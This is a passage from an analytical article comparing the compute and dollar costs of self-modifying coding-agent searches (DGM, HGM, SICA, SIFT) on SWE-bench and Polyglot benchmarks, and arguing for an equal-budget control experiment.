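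The full DGM therefore cost more partly because more of its children worked. A broken child costs little because the search drops it after at most ten tasks. A best-only run would probably have cost closer to $10,000 with 26 working children and closer to $22,000 with 41, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many working children best-only selection produced either.

SICA, the original best-only system, gained 36 points on its SWE-bench tasks for about $7,000, or 5.1 points per $1,000. That is nearly four times the DGM's rate, even though the $7,000 also paid for tests on three other benchmarks. But SICA and the DGM had different starting agents, tasks and time limits, so the difference in rates can't be attributed to best-only selection.

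None of these ratios includes the cost of running the final agent. Zhang and colleagues note that the DGM's better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. An agent's higher running cost recurs with every task, unlike the one-time cost of the search.

### Tests and edits

In later systems, too, testing usually costs more than editing. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, creating a new agent cost about $0.12, having a language model compare it with ten others cost about $0.44, and testing it on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6.00.

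Self-modification takes a larger share of the compute when tests are short. A 100-round run of *Hyperagents* used about 84 million tokens, of which 33 million went on self-modification. During testing, its agents mostly judged papers, which took about 5,000 tokens per paper, compared with about 15,000 for a Polyglot evaluation.

These proportions matter for the HGM because a budget of 800 evaluations doesn't count edits. Within that budget, the HGM can create about 56 agents, and the DGM about 13 if it tests them all fully. If an edit uses as much compute as one evaluation, the HGM's extra edits raise its total compute by about 5%. In their runs of the HGM, Liu and colleagues found that the numbers of tokens used for edits and evaluations were of a similar order of magnitude.

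In *Hyperagents*, however, an average edit used about 330,000 tokens, the same number as 22 Polyglot evaluations. At that rate, the HGM would use nearly twice as many tokens as the DGM. Given their gains on Polyglot, the DGM would gain more per token than the HGM once an edit used more tokens than about 11 evaluations. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments with the HGM, the DGM and SICA, but they don't say how much they spent on each system, so we can't rank the three by cost.

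### Points per evaluation and per CPU-hour

Wang and colleagues report allocated CPU-hours, the processor time they reserved for each search. The table shows the Polyglot searches, each with 800 evaluations.

| System | Gain in points | CPU-hours | Points per 100 evaluations | Points per 100 CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGM (lineage-based) | 10.2 | 347 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| DGM (archive sampling) | 6.8 | 2,385 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
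| SICA (best-only) | 5.1 | 572 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The HGM leads on both measures. The DGM produced a better agent than SICA from the same number of evaluations, but SICA gained three times as much per CPU-hour, almost entirely because it used fewer hours. SICA's final agent solved three more tasks than the starting agent, but a gain of only one task would still have put it narrowly ahead of the DGM per hour.

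On SWE-Verified-60, the HGM gained 3.2 points per 100 hours over 517 hours, and the DGM gained 1.1 points per 100 hours over 1,231 hours. SICA has no figure for hours because its run did not finish.

The DGM's total of 2,385 hours on Polyglot is surprisingly high. Wang and colleagues stopped each agent run after an hour, so 800 evaluations and the edits between them could involve at most about 880 hours of agent runs. If each run needed one processor, the DGM's processors were idle for more than 60% of the total. Moving from SWE-Verified-60 to Polyglot also nearly doubled the DGM's hours but cut the HGM's by a third. These differences probably come more from scheduling and the speed of the language models than from the rule for choosing parents.

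Allocated CPU-hours also leave out most of the computing. The language model runs on graphics processors, often at another company.

### How parallel running helps the HGM

The HGM gives each processor a new test or edit as soon as that processor is free, without waiting for the others to finish. If four processors each start one task, and three tasks take 10 minutes while the fourth takes an hour, a search that waits for all four reserves four processor-hours for an hour and a half of work.

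The other rules could also use this engineering improvement. An archive search can choose its next parent from the results it already has. A best-only search can keep modifying the current leader while tests of other agents continue, or several best-only searches can run side by side. If the DGM and SICA had also needed only 347 hours on Polyglot, they would have gained 2.0 and 1.5 points per 100 hours, compared with the HGM's 2.9. This would be the same ranking as for gains per evaluation.

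*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* shows that archive sampling can run this way, since SIFT draws its parents from the whole archive. With the same small Qwen model as the HGM, two SIFT searches took 224 and 188 CPU-hours and cost about $34 each. Averaged over five runs, most of SIFT's speed-up came from running in parallel, and the rest came from modifying agents before their tests had finished. The two systems may have used different hardware and numbers of tests, so these totals don't show that SIFT is more efficient than the HGM.

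Because the HGM and MGM share a scheduler, they took similar amounts of time in Liu and colleagues' equal-budget searches. The HGM took 93 hours on SWE-Verified-60 and the MGM took 96. On Polyglot, they took 44 and 40 hours, respectively. These figures are elapsed time on a machine with eight graphics processors, not allocated CPU-hours. The MGM's larger gain per hour therefore came from finding better agents rather than from working faster.

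*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, a newer comparison, reports three new runs each of the DGM and the HGM with a DeepSeek model, and measures time, evaluations and the cost of model use. The paper also cautions that running-time ratios depend on the configuration. For example, the time limit per edit was 30 minutes for the DGM and an hour for the HGM.

### Average gains and the next dollar

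Searches tend to make the easy improvements first, so their average gain per unit of compute usually overstates what more compute would add and favors searches that stop early. In an extreme case, SICA gained 10 points on SWE-Verified-60 in 360 evaluations before it crashed. Its average of 2.8 points per 100 evaluations exceeds the HGM's 2.1 and the DGM's 1.7 only because the crash ended its run early, while the other two used their full budgets.

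Its original run shows how quickly the gain per dollar can fall. If every round cost the same, the first four rounds cost about $1,900 and raised the best score by 21 points, or 11 points per $1,000. The next ten cost about $4,700 and added 15 points, or 3.2 per $1,000.

Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-editor version of the DGM also made most of its progress early, so its average of 1.9 points per $1,000 overstates what more money would have bought. The full DGM scored 11 points more for an extra $12,000, or 0.9 points per $1,000. Someone with $22,000 might reasonably choose the full DGM despite its lower average, while someone with $10,000 might choose the fixed editor.

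It would be more useful to compare the searches at equal budgets by plotting each one's best score against the resources used so far. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a study of searches over ordinary programs, does this for both the number of evaluations and the cost of the language model. Each method ran five times with each of three models. The DGM and HGM studies plot scores against rounds or CPU-hours, but not dollars.

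### How falling prices affect the figures

Dollar figures go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a search that cost $22,000 in 2025 would cost about $1,700 a year later. But the saving comes largely from switching to newer models, which also changes the experiment. A newer model may start with a higher score, make fewer harmful edits and leave less room for improvement.

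If the prices of editing and testing agents fall by the same proportion, the ratio between two searches' costs doesn't change. But the price of the model that edits agents may fall faster or slower than the price of the model that runs them on tests. Cheaper edits would help the HGM more than the DGM, because the HGM makes more edits for the same number of tests.

Even on the same date, dollars and tokens can rank two runs in opposite orders. Yang and colleagues ran their ten-generation SelfSearch with two models. Excluding the final tests, the run with DeepSeek V4 Pro used 37.5 million tokens and cost $4.03, while the run with GPT-5.6 Sol used 5.6 million tokens and cost $6.52. Discounts for repeated text also affect the cost. In *AgenticEvolve*'s price list, one DeepSeek model costs $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.003 per million for input the provider has recently processed.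 If a study records each kind of token separately, readers can recalculate the cost at later prices.

Which method costs more also varies between studies. The DGM's archive run cost more than twice as much as its latest-only run, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments archive search cost 39% less than latest-only search with one pair of models and 8% less with the other.

### The missing equal-budget control

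The $22,000 spent on the full DGM could have paid for two best-only runs at $11,000 each, or three at about $7,300 each. A fair test of archive sampling would therefore compare one archive run with several independent best-only runs with the same total budget. No published experiment on self-modifying agents appears to include this control.

Repeating the best-only search and keeping the best result could close much of the gap. The simulations based on the DGM's logs suggested a standard deviation of about 8.5 points between SWE-bench runs. If best-only runs vary as much and average 39.7%, the better of two would score about 44.5% on average, and the best of three about 47%. The archive's lead would shrink from 10.3 points to about 5.5 with two runs and about 3 with three. These estimates assume that the researchers can tell which agent is best, so in practice the improvement would be somewhat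 smaller. In the mathematical program searches described earlier, five best-only runs came within 1.4 points of the best schedule tested at the same budget.

The control needs three separate sets of tasks: one to guide the searches, one to pick the best agent from the several best-only runs, and one to measure the agent picked. Without the third set, the reported result would be the highest of several noisy scores, which would make the best-only runs look too good. The archive search should also be able to submit several of its top agents for testing on the second set, since otherwise only the best-only runs would benefit from the extra testing. All the searches should use the same scheduler, and the budget should cover both edits and tests.

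*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* comes closest to this design. It compares search rules at equal numbers of evaluations, with twelve runs per rule, and scores the final agents on new tasks. One rule chooses parents by Thompson sampling, as the HGM does. Another ranks proposed edits by the parent's score alone, which in practice means modifying the best agent so far. The tests used Polyglot and HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises.

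| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Parent's score only | HGM-style selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.4% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 84.2% | 85.1% |

HGM-style selection did better than the score-only rule in all four settings. Treating the runs as independent, its lead was about two standard errors on Polyglot and less than one on HumanEval+. But the two rules used their evaluations very differently. On Polyglot, each run of the score-only rule used 7,680 of its 9,280 evaluations to fit a formula that predicts how good an edit will be. That left enough for only 24 rounds of search, compared with 144 for HGM-style selection.

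The score-only rule didn't need that formula, because ranking edits by their parents' scores gives the same order. A plain best-only search could have skipped the fitting and used all 144 rounds. The experiment therefore compares a long lineage-based search with a short best-only one. It is also unclear how closely the HGM-style rule follows the original, because the description is inconsistent about whether the draws use an agent's own results or those of its whole clade.

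Cost helps explain why researchers haven't run the full control. If results vary as much as the simulations suggest, detecting a 10-point difference would take about a dozen repetitions on each side. At $22,000 each, these would cost more than $500,000 in total. Searches over ordinary programs are much cheaper to repeat. A typical 100-round run in the collection that Pelleriti and colleagues studied used about 2.2 million tokens, compared with 84 million for a run of *Hyperagents*.

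The control is now affordable on Polyglot. SIFT's searches with the small Qwen model cost $34 each, so 24 would cost about $820. Its search with o3-mini cost more, but the published figures are inconsistent. The text gives $150 and 42 CPU-hours for 30 rounds, while a table lists $87 and 59 CPU-hours for 20. Even at $150 each, 24 searches would cost $3,600, less than a fifth of what the DGM's single SWE-bench run cost in 2025.
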